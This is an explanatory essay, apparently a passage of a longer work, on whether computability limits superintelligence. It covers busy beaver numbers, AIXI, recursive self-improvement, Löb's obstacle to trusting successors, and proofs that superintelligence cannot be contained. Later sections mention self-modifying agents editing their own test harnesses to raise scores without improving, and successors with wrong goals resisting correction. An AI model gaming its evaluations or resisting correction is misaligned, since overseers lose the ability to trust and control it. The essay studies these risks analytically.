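But the main problem is that Wiedermann requires a superintelligence to solve problems that human minds could not solve even in principle, which Bostrom's definition does not require. Wiedermann expects future systems to solve the problems within human reach much faster and more reliably than people do. A machine that did this in practically every field would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, so Wiedermann's conclusion does not rule out superintelligence in that sense.

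Grabowska and Gunia (2024) defend a narrower claim, that quantum technologies alone will not bring superintelligence. This claim is easier to accept, since quantum computers are subject to the same limit, and it leaves open the possibility that superintelligence could arise another way.

### A limit that everyone shares

Fox compares the class of computable functions to the speed of light, treating both as constants of nature. Nothing travels faster than light, but many things travel much faster than a person can run. If human minds are computable, undecidability limits them exactly as it limits machines, so it does not show which can be more intelligent. Exempting human minds requires an argument like Lucas's or Penrose's.

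The halting proof even implies that no program is the best at predicting which programs halt. Suppose a program H sometimes reports whether another program halts, is never wrong, and keeps running when it cannot tell. The program q from that proof does the opposite of whatever H reports about it. Any report H made about q would therefore be wrong, so H makes none, and q waits forever without halting. If we add this fact to H, the new program is right wherever H was right, and also right about q. The same proof gives another program that the new one cannot report on, and we can add that case too. Adding one case at a time is a weak way to become more intelligent, but we can always do it again.

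Undecidability plays no part in chess. The game is finite, so a program could find the best move in any position by following every line of play to its end, although the search would take far too long. Leike and Hutter give chess, Go and backgammon as examples of problems that become trivial with unlimited computing power. Chess programs that fall well short of perfection already beat every human player. Much of what people would want from a superintelligence resembles chess in this respect. Designing a particular drug or proving a particular theorem calls for one good answer, whereas undecidability concerns methods that must be right in infinitely many cases.

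The theorems do rule out omniscience, but a machine could be ignorant of infinitely many truths and still know a great deal more than we do. The blog post *Why Artificial Superintelligence Can't Escape the Void* lists things that no superintelligence could do, including proving all mathematical truths and deciding whether any given program halts. It adds that the same limits apply to people, and advises readers to stop expecting a superintelligence to be omniscient.

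### How far up the limit is for busy beavers

A machine's ability can be compared with a human's even on a problem that no computer can solve in general. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó considered Turing machines that have n states, use the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a tape full of zeros. Some of these machines run forever. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before halting.

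Anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether any given n-state machine halts from this starting position, using S(n) as Wiedermann's machines use advice. Since this version of the halting problem is undecidable too, no program computes S(n) for every n. An overestimate would work as well as the exact number, so no computable function stays above S. Wiedermann had this kind of growth in mind when he argued that faster hardware would not help.

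When he wrote, nobody had settled the value for five states. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, which a computer can simulate in a moment. The hard part was showing that no other five-state machine runs longer and then stops. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge proved that none does, which settled the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The collaboration had to find reasons why the non-halting machines never stop, because running them for longer would not have been enough. The proof assistant Coq checked every step. In July 2026 volunteers finished translating the proof into Lean. One of them used Claude to translate all of it except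 the arguments about two especially awkward machines, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026).

With six states the numbers become much larger. The record in June 2025 was a machine that runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps before halting. The double arrow means a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. The record is a tower of tens whose height is itself a tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a tower about eight tens high. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) describes such numbers as physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

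Nobody knows S(6), but few machines remain unsolved. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives 608 on one contributor's list as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. The same contributor's list had 1,314 in January, according to an earlier version of the page, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* (2026). AI has contributed substantially to this decline. The bulletin's September issue, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), attributes much of that month's rise in solved machines to AI solvers.

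Some of the remaining machines are hard for reasons unrelated to their running times. Antihydra, which the collaboration identified in June 2024, in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to occur as randomly as heads and tails in coin tosses. If so, the even numbers build up a lead that the odd ones are extremely unlikely ever to overcome. Antihydra therefore almost certainly runs forever, but at the end of October nobody had proved that it does. Finding S(6) requires settling whether Antihydra halts.

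Gödel's theorem limits what can be proved about S(n) for larger n. Mathematicians can build a Turing machine that lists every proof from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard foundation of mathematics, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. If the machine has n states, ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) either. If it could, it could also prove that the machine is still running after S(n) steps, and therefore that the machine never halts.

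The first explicit machine that escapes ZF in this way, which Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published in 2016, had 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* traces how others shrank it:

| Date | States |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910, then 1,919, then 748 |
| July 2024 | 643 |
| August 2025 | 432 |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 |

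People used AI models in each of the last three steps, either to find the machine or to write a formal proof about it. On 16 November someone used a GPT model to find a 192-state machine that halts only if Quine's set theory New Foundations is inconsistent, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on the social network Mathstodon. New Foundations is weaker than ZF, so this machine does not break the record for ZF.

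ZF therefore stops settling busy beaver numbers somewhere between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that the point is no higher than 20. A superintelligence that reasoned from ZF alone would have to stop there. It could go further by adopting stronger axioms, as people can, but no mechanical method would take it through all the values. Humans have settled the values up to five states, so even on an uncomputable function, a reasoner could be clearly better than us by settling the value for six states, or seven.

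### The highest score an agent could get

Computability theory does have something to tell us about a maximum, once we have a way of measuring intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that scores an agent by how well it does across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. A high score requires an agent to do well in many environments, especially simple ones, without knowing in advance which one it is in.

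The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It learns by a version of Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that uses every program that might be producing the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The method learns quickly. Leike and Hutter note that if a predictor that knew the true probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a multiple of √E. AIXI applies this method to environments that respond to its actions. It considers each possible course of action, averages the future reward over all the environments consistent with its experience, and takes the best next action.

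No program can be AIXI, because finding the averages would require knowing what every program eventually outputs. Some uncomputable functions are still limit computable, which means a program can keep revising its answer to get closer and closer to the right one, although nobody can tell when the answer is close enough. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, is not even limit computable.

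Leike and Hutter found two causes. First, two actions may have exactly equal value, and detecting the tie is hard, even though it doesn't matter which of them AIXI takes. They solved this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. Second, the original definition calculates future reward on the condition that the agent survives forever, which no finite computation can confirm. They solved this by defining the value step by step. The resulting agent is limit computable. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proposes limit computability as a requirement for any ideal of a perfect agent, because an ideal that no program can approach would not help anyone build one.

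One of their results concerns an agent that already knows which environment it is in, as in chess. If a program can compute that environment's probabilities, then a program can also compute actions as close to optimal as we like. AIXI, by contrast, is uncomputable because it has to learn in every computable environment at once.

Ordinary programs can also come as close to the maximum score as we like. Rewards far enough in the future contribute almost nothing to an agent's expected total, so an agent that copies AIXI for some large finite number of steps loses very little. Leike and Hutter point out that over a fixed number of steps there are only finitely many ways to behave, so a finite table can store the best one, and a program can read the table. We have no method for finding that table, and it would be enormous. Still, such programs exist, so only the exact maximum is beyond computers,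 and there is no reason to think that humans score anywhere near it.

The measure's relevance to real machines is open to dispute. The length of the shortest program depends on the universal machine that runs it, so choosing a different machine changes the weights and can change which agent scores highest. AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if it uses the same universal machine as the measure. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) raises this objection, arguing that software's performance depends on whatever interprets it and connects it to the world, so a claim about the intelligence of the software alone is subjective. This is a good reason to distrust fine comparisons between agents, but it does not support a ceiling near the human level.

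### Powerful predictors cannot be simple

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short, elegant program is nearly as general as Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run. Legg defines a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of 0s and 1s and guesses the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on that sequence. Legg gives predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and measures the complexity of a predictor or a sequence by the length of the shortest program for it.

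For any predictor p, there is a sequence on which every one of its guesses is wrong. We generate the sequence by repeatedly running p on the symbols so far and adding the opposite of its guess. The program that does this consists of p and a few more instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence it always gets wrong must have complexity greater than n, so the predictor must have complexity of at least about n. Guessing at random some of the time does not help, because the sequence can always continue with whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to choose.

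This limit applies to all computable intelligence, but it does not stop predictors from improving. Legg also proved that for every n there is a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n, and that its own complexity need be only slightly more than n. The predictor has a built-in number, h, which is how many programs of length n or less go on producing symbols forever. To guess the next symbol of a sequence, it runs all the programs of length n or less side by side until h of them have produced enough symbols, and then follows one whose output matches the sequence so far. The predictor eventually excludes every program that stops producing symbols, and from then on its guesses are right. The proof shows that such predictors exist for every n, but not how to build them, because no general method can calculate h.

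Under the theorem, a predictor must also succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity, including the one designed to defeat it. A simple predictor can do very well on other sequences, even extremely complex ones. For example, a program that always guesses 0 eventually stops making mistakes on any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complex the beginning. An AI would meet its worst case in practice only if it faced something that could simulate it and always do the opposite of what it predicted. A human forecaster whose mind is computable has the same kind of worst case.

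Legg's second result is that a formal system whose theorems are true cannot prove that any particular predictor is powerful beyond a certain level. The reasoning resembles Gödel's. Suppose such a system proved, for some very large n, that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could search through the system's proofs, find the first one of this kind, and print the predictor. The program needs to contain only the system's axioms and rules, the number n, and instructions for searching. But a predictor this powerful has complexity of about n or more, so for large enough n no program that short can print it. The system therefore contains no such proof, although predictors of that power exist.

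The level at which this happens depends on how many bits it takes to describe the formal system. The 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF takes about 4,200 bits to write out as a table, or some 500 characters of text. This suggests that the level for ZF is in the thousands of bits, though the exact figure depends on the programming language. Large trained models occupy many billions of bits, so the need for complexity does not prevent people from building powerful systems. Legg's theorems rule out a short program that predicts everything of high complexity. They also rule out proving just how general a sufficiently general predictor is. People might still build such a predictor and learn its abilities from experience, which is close to what Gödel told Wang about a machine that equals human mathematicians.

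## The argument that undecidability blocks self-improvement

In the mid-1960s I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". This is now called recursive self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at improving itself. One objection is that a careful machine would replace itself only with a version it had proved to be better and still safe, and that undecidability or incompleteness rules out such proofs. If so, self-improvement never starts, or soon stops. The objection is right about some of these proofs, but it assumes that improvement requires them.

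### Reading the code of the next version

The simplest form of the objection uses Rice's theorem. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, considers an AI that searches through possible programs for its own replacement. The AI would have to test each candidate for intelligence, and Rice's theorem rules out a test that works on every program. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, applies the theorem to AIs that read each other's code. Many thought experiments assume that one agent can learn how another makes decisions by studying its source code. According to the post, no agent can do this reliably, even with a clone's code or its own.

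People who replied to the post pointed out, as Rice had, that special methods can still work for particular programs. One mentioned the programming languages Idris and Coq, which check a program before it runs and accept only programs certain to halt. Another objected that the post's reasoning would imply that we can never show anything about any program.

The replies are right, and they apply especially well to self-improvement, because the improver chooses which program to assess. To get a successor that is certain to halt, an AI can write it in Coq and discard any draft it cannot analyse. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem with Rice's theorem. Clones are even easier to check, because an AI can compare the two programs' text letter by letter, and identical deterministic programs do the same thing when given the same input.

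Yampolskiy thinks other difficulties remain. A rewrite might make a program better at chess and worse at poker, and it is unclear whether that is an improvement. He also argues that a system cannot fully model itself, because the model would fill its memory and leave no room to record the result. This is a problem for a machine that has to predict everything it will compute. But programmers routinely speed up one part of a large program without simulating the rest, and a machine could do the same to its own code.

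### Programs that write more complex programs

Another form of the objection concerns information. Information here is measured, as in Legg's theorems, by algorithmic complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A program without any input cannot print a program much more complex than itself, because running the first already produces the second.

Yampolskiy reports a similar bound, due to Matt Mahoney, for a long series of rewrites. Suppose program P₁ writes P₂, P₂ writes P₃, and so on. Anyone who has P₁ and the number n can reconstruct Pₙ by running the process until it reaches the nth program. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so, apart from small terms,

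K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n.

After a billion rewrites, the newest program can be only about 30 bits more complex than the first.

The bound is correct, but complexity is a poor measure of ability. A program that adds random digits to its own text becomes more complex without getting better at anything. Programs have also reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against themselves, and their algorithmic complexity stayed low. The trained network consists of millions of numbers, but anyone could regenerate them from the rules of the game, the training code and the random seed. Training adds the results of a great deal of computation, which K does not measure because it places no limit on running time.

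The bound also applies only to a sealed system. An AI that runs experiments or reads new data takes in outside information, so its successors can be correspondingly more complex. Sealing does limit how general a predictor the system can become. By Legg's theorem, a predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex, so a sealed program could not come to learn every sequence up to a level much above its own initial complexity.

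Yampolskiy also sketches a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, and then rewrites itself into a program that can. The rewriting was part of how the original program solved the problem, so the original could solve it after all, which contradicts the assumption. The contradiction disappears if we distinguish what a program can do now from what it can eventually do. The proof's reasoning would also imply that a student who cannot solve an equation today could not learn to solve it with a year of study.

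Diminishing returns are a more serious worry. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and is applied to its own code. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. None of the theorems shows whether AI research behaves like this, which is an empirical question. Yampolskiy concluded that limits on intelligence exist but that we are probably very far from them. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) describes the earlier paper as leaning towards the view that a runaway increase in intelligence will happen.

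### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Proof would be most valuable for preserving an AI's goals. Suppose each rewrite has one chance in a thousand of damaging them, independently of the others. After a thousand rewrites, the chance that the goals are still intact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A valid proof, from true assumptions, that a rewrite preserves the goals would remove this risk. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that require such a proof before each rewrite, and found that a theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits which rewrites they can approve.

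One might expect a formal system F to endorse its own proofs, by proving "if F proves P, then P" for every statement P. Löb's theorem is that F can prove this only for those statements P that it already proves outright. The proof uses Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves P, then P".
2. Add "not P" to F as an axiom. The larger system can now prove that F does not prove P.
3. F fails to prove P exactly when F is consistent with "not P". The larger system has therefore proved its own consistency.
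4. By Gödel's second theorem, the larger system must be inconsistent. This means that "not P" contradicts F, so F proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", the statement "if F proves P, then P" means that F is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second theorem.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule in the same system. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the agent must also prove in T, for every action b the successor might think of, that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about b only if it already proves that b is safe. So if T proved it about every action, T would prove that every action is safe,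 including the disastrous ones.

The agent could approve the successor by proving in advance that each of the successor's actions is safe, but then it would gain little from the successor's greater intelligence. The agent also cannot give a general proof that an exact copy of itself is trustworthy, because the obstacle doesn't depend on the successor being more intelligent. LessWrong's entry on *tiling agents*, meaning agents that produce similar or slightly better versions of themselves in a repeating pattern, calls this problem the Löbian obstacle.

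There are several partial ways round it:

- The agent can use a stronger system than its successor, consisting of T and an axiom that T's proofs are trustworthy. It can then prove that a successor using T is safe. But that successor can only approve one with a still weaker system, so each generation reasons from less than the one before. An agent that starts with ten such axioms stacked on top of T can have ten generations of successors before they run out.
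- The agent can ask for less, and prove only that its successor will follow the same rule of acting on proofs in T. This is easy to prove from the code. It gives up the proof that the outcomes will be good, and it ties every later generation to T, so none of them can adopt a better logic.
- Logicians can look for systems in which agents fully trust successors that reason as they do. Such trust can lead to what Yampolskiy lists as the procrastination paradox. An agent has to press a button at some point, and it does not matter when. It reasons that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. Every successor reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.
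- The agent can settle for high probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. These agents give up certainty.

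The last option is closest to how people behave. A company hiring a mathematician more able than anyone on its staff looks at her record, without first proving that all her future theorems will be true.

### Improvement by proof and by experiment

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improving system that does require proof. *Gödel Machines*, which he first published in 2003, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program starts with some method of solving problems and a proof searcher, whose axioms describe the hardware, the initial code and a utility function that defines the machine's goal. The searcher systematically tries programs that generate proofs. When it finds a proof that a rewrite is useful, the machine carries out that rewrite.

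"Useful" here means better than continuing to search for a different rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine makes globally optimal, since the machine has already proved that waiting for another would be no better. But the machine can make only improvements whose usefulness is provable from its axioms. Löb's theorem also makes it hard for the machine to replace its proof searcher with a better one that uses the same axioms, because the machine cannot prove in general that whatever the new searcher proves is true.

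Schmidhuber argued in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. This is true only if humans also have to prove that a rewrite is useful, using the same axioms. In practice, programmers try a change and see whether it helps.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that works this way. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a code-testing tool designed for one setting may confuse an agent in another. Their system therefore tests changes on coding benchmarks instead of requiring proof.

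It begins with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a small body of Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each round has the same steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring so far.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark tests and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which makes a new agent.
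4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Agents that score worse than their parents stay in the archive, because a change that doesn't help at first may make a later one possible. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems in existing Python software, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. They also ran the best agents with other language models, and on the benchmark those agents had not evolved on.

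| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The gains on unfamiliar models and tasks suggest that the agents had not merely adapted to one test. A human programmer might have made similar improvements, such as viewing files a few lines at a time, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

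Two comparisons bear on whether the self-improvement was recursive. When only the first agent did the rewriting, gains soon tapered off. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest version, one bad change made later progress harder.

However, the language model never changed, and the agents could not edit the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The system improved the software around a model, which falls far short of designing a better model.

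Other researchers have extended this idea. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the success of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. None of these systems has to prove that a change is beneficial before making it.

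### AI speeding up AI research

AI companies also improve their models by experiment, and in late 2026 the main question was how much the models were contributing. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

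Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support the view that there was a single jump with no lasting change in pace, but that Anthropic's internal models make this view hard to maintain. Outsiders cannot fully check the case, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

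Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical. He points out that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Yampolskiy had a partial answer in 2015, when he classed collaboration between people and AI systems as *indirect* recursive improvement. He didn't think the collaboration that existed then counted as self-improvement, because the human scientists were not themselves improving.

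By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some components were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Automating part of the work can speed up the whole surprisingly little. If people still have to do half the work at their old speed, making the other half instantaneous only doubles the overall pace. By the end of November, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, but it makes the October finding less reassuring to anyone who hoped for a slow pace.

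The evidence favours a real speed-up at Anthropic, but its size is uncertain and so is how general it is. Neither side of this dispute relies on undecidability. Researchers train a model and test it without first proving that it will be better than the last one. The work that people still have to do could hold AI research back, as could a shortage of computing power or good ideas.

### Goals that survive each rewrite

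Testing works well for capability because a more capable system solves more problems, and a change that fails can be discarded. It works less well for goals because two systems with different goals may behave identically on every test but differently in an untested situation. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. Yampolskiy similarly worries that initially harmless bugs could build up until the system misjudges its own successors.

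It also matters whether a system can change its own tests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not change how the system selected parents, but Zhang and colleagues include the evaluation harnesses, the software that runs the tests, among the parts that can be self-modified. An agent that can edit its own test can raise its score without getting better. A system that could rewrite everything would lack even the fixed selection procedure, and a successor with the wrong goals might resist correction. Tests may also fail to keep pace, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

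Löb's theorem therefore matters more for safety than for progress. It prevents a system from using its own axioms to prove, in general, that successors relying on the same axioms can be trusted. It doesn't imply that the successors' goals will change, and people who accept stronger axioms may be able to prove what the system cannot. A 2026 proof that safety under self-modification is undecidable likewise rules out a general method for checking safety, but a particular design might still be checked. Without a proof, a developer must decide how much risk to accept at each rewrite, and an AI that ignores the problem may improve faster than one that stops to look for a proof.

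## The proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained

If nobody can prove that an AI's goals are safe, people might still prevent harm by confining it. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that reliable confinement is impossible too. They posted their proof online in July 2016 and published a revised version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021. The proof centers on a short, correct theorem about programs in general, but the argument fails at the further assumption needed to apply the theorem to superintelligence.

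### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues start from assumptions that favour containment. They suppose that experts hold a superintelligence in perfect isolation and can test it before deciding whether to release it. They also assume that any given run of a program either harms someone or does not, so the difficulty they find does not come from the vagueness of the word "harm".

The AI runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world. Containing it involves two functions:

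- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE if it would not.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm, then disables the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

Anyone who had Harm could build Control. Anyone who had Control could answer Harm's question by seeing whether it let the program run. The proof that neither can exist uses a program called HaltHarm:

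```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

Here T is any Turing machine, I is any input for it, and HarmHumans() is an explicit operation that harms people and takes a finite time. Running T hurts nobody, because a Turing machine has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if T finishes and the program reaches its second line:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE ⇔ T halts on I.

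If Harm always gave the right answer, we could use it to decide the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so Harm does not exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a forbidden safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This is HaltHarm with a particular search in place of T. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. There is none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program is harmless exactly when the conjecture is true, so Harm would have to settle the conjecture. It would also have to settle every other question about whether a mechanical search ever finds anything.

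### What strict containment demands

According to the paper's glossary, a superintelligent machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". The last clause makes the standard much stricter than safety requires, because the control strategy must block every harmful run without ever blocking a harmless one.

Suppose a guard blocks the Goldbach program because it cannot determine what the program will do. If the conjecture is true, the program is harmless, so the guard has failed at strict containment even though nobody has been harmed. A guard that blocks everything fails for the same reason. In the terms used for checkers, the theorem shows that no guard that always answers can be both sound and complete over all programs. It does not rule out sound guards, and many exist.

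Alfonseca and colleagues include the clause because, they argue, complete isolation, such as keeping the AI in a metal cage that blocks all signals, would give up the enormous benefits people hope for. But to get those benefits, a guard only has to allow enough useful programs, which is much less than allowing every harmless one. Pérez-Acle works out a weaker standard of this kind, in which the guard needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit programs in between, such as the Goldbach program. Such a list exists for some sets of obligations and not for others, so engineers still have something to work on under this standard.

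The theorem also requires Control to decide, before R starts, whether R will cause harm. A different guard could let HaltHarm run T indefinitely and intervene only when the program is about to execute HarmHumans(). That guard would prevent the harm without predicting whether T halts, but it would have to recognise the harmful operation when it came.

### From all programs to one superintelligence

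The theorem is about all programs, and a superintelligence would be one program. To bridge the gap, Alfonseca and colleagues add what they call Assumption 2, which has three parts:

1. R can simulate a universal machine.
2. The possible inputs D include everything that a universal machine could run.
3. The language in which R is written contains at least one operation that harms humans.

They infer that the superintelligence is in effect a "super-set of the Turing machines", so judging it requires judging all of them. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

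The first part is easy to grant if we ignore limits on memory, because any general-purpose computer is then a universal machine. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is one too. But the paper's formal definition of a superintelligent machine requires only that it be programmable, take input from the world, act on the world, and be able to simulate a universal machine. The definition doesn't mention intelligence, so a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory and a printer would qualify. If the argument proved that no superintelligence can be contained, it would also prove that the home computer can't be.

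It is also doubtful that a superintelligence able to simulate every machine is therefore as hard to judge as every machine. A flight simulator can reproduce any crash without endangering anyone. Whether a simulated act has real effects depends on how the simulator is connected to the world, which Assumption 2 does not cover.

### The reply from Cambridge

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (February 2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk accepted the theorem but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. They were concerned that popular summaries made AI safety research look pointless. Their main reply was that engineers do not have to judge arbitrary programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Similarly, engineers can reason about the particular program they are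 writing, and can write it to make that reasoning easier. People have already verified, for example, that an operating system correctly implements its design.

CSER acknowledges that Assumption 2 is meant to block this reply, because an AI that might run any program as a subroutine seems to make arbitrary programs relevant again. But nobody has to build an AI that way. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a machine that ran programs at random would hardly count as superintelligent. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do.

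The centre qualifies its own argument by adding that a program may be predictable in principle and still be so complex that its consequences surprise everyone. The centre calls this a great potential source of risk.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argue that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, won't work for superintelligence because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They say a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

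These are good reasons to expect verification to be hard, but they do not make it impossible. Simple programs are easy to verify even in the most powerful languages. An unlimited range of inputs does not rule out verification either, since a single proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

### One program, infinitely many inputs

The Cambridge reply has a gap, however. It illustrates the proof with a different program for each machine under test, then observes that engineers only deal with particular programs. But in the original proof, HaltHarm is a single, fixed program that receives the machine T and its input I as data. So even when engineers have settled on one program and can read all of its code, there may be no algorithm that can determine which inputs will make it do harm.

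Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, give this rejoinder in a form that fits current AI systems. Their agent is a fixed language model that can ask a separate computing device to run programs for it. One such agent, which they call a relay, works as follows:

1. It receives an input x and asks the device to run a harmless program p on x.
2. If p finishes, the agent asks the device to run a dangerous program q.
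3. It stops.

The agent makes each of its own decisions quickly, and its description never changes. Let p be a universal machine, which is harmless by itself and halts on some inputs but runs forever on others. The relay is unsafe on x exactly when p halts on x. No algorithm can decide which inputs are unsafe, or even list all the safe ones.

The reply is stronger now than it would have been in 2021. CSER said that an AI need not run arbitrary programs, but Franco and Gershenson point out that current agents routinely write and run code, mostly without direct human supervision.

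Still, only the exact sorting of inputs into safe and unsafe is undecidable here. Someone deciding whether to deploy the relay would ask whether it is safe on every input. It is not, because p halts on some inputs and q then runs. HaltHarm is also unsafe, since it does harm whenever T stops at once. An engineer would reject both programs after reading a few lines.

### An interpreter that can run anything and harm nobody

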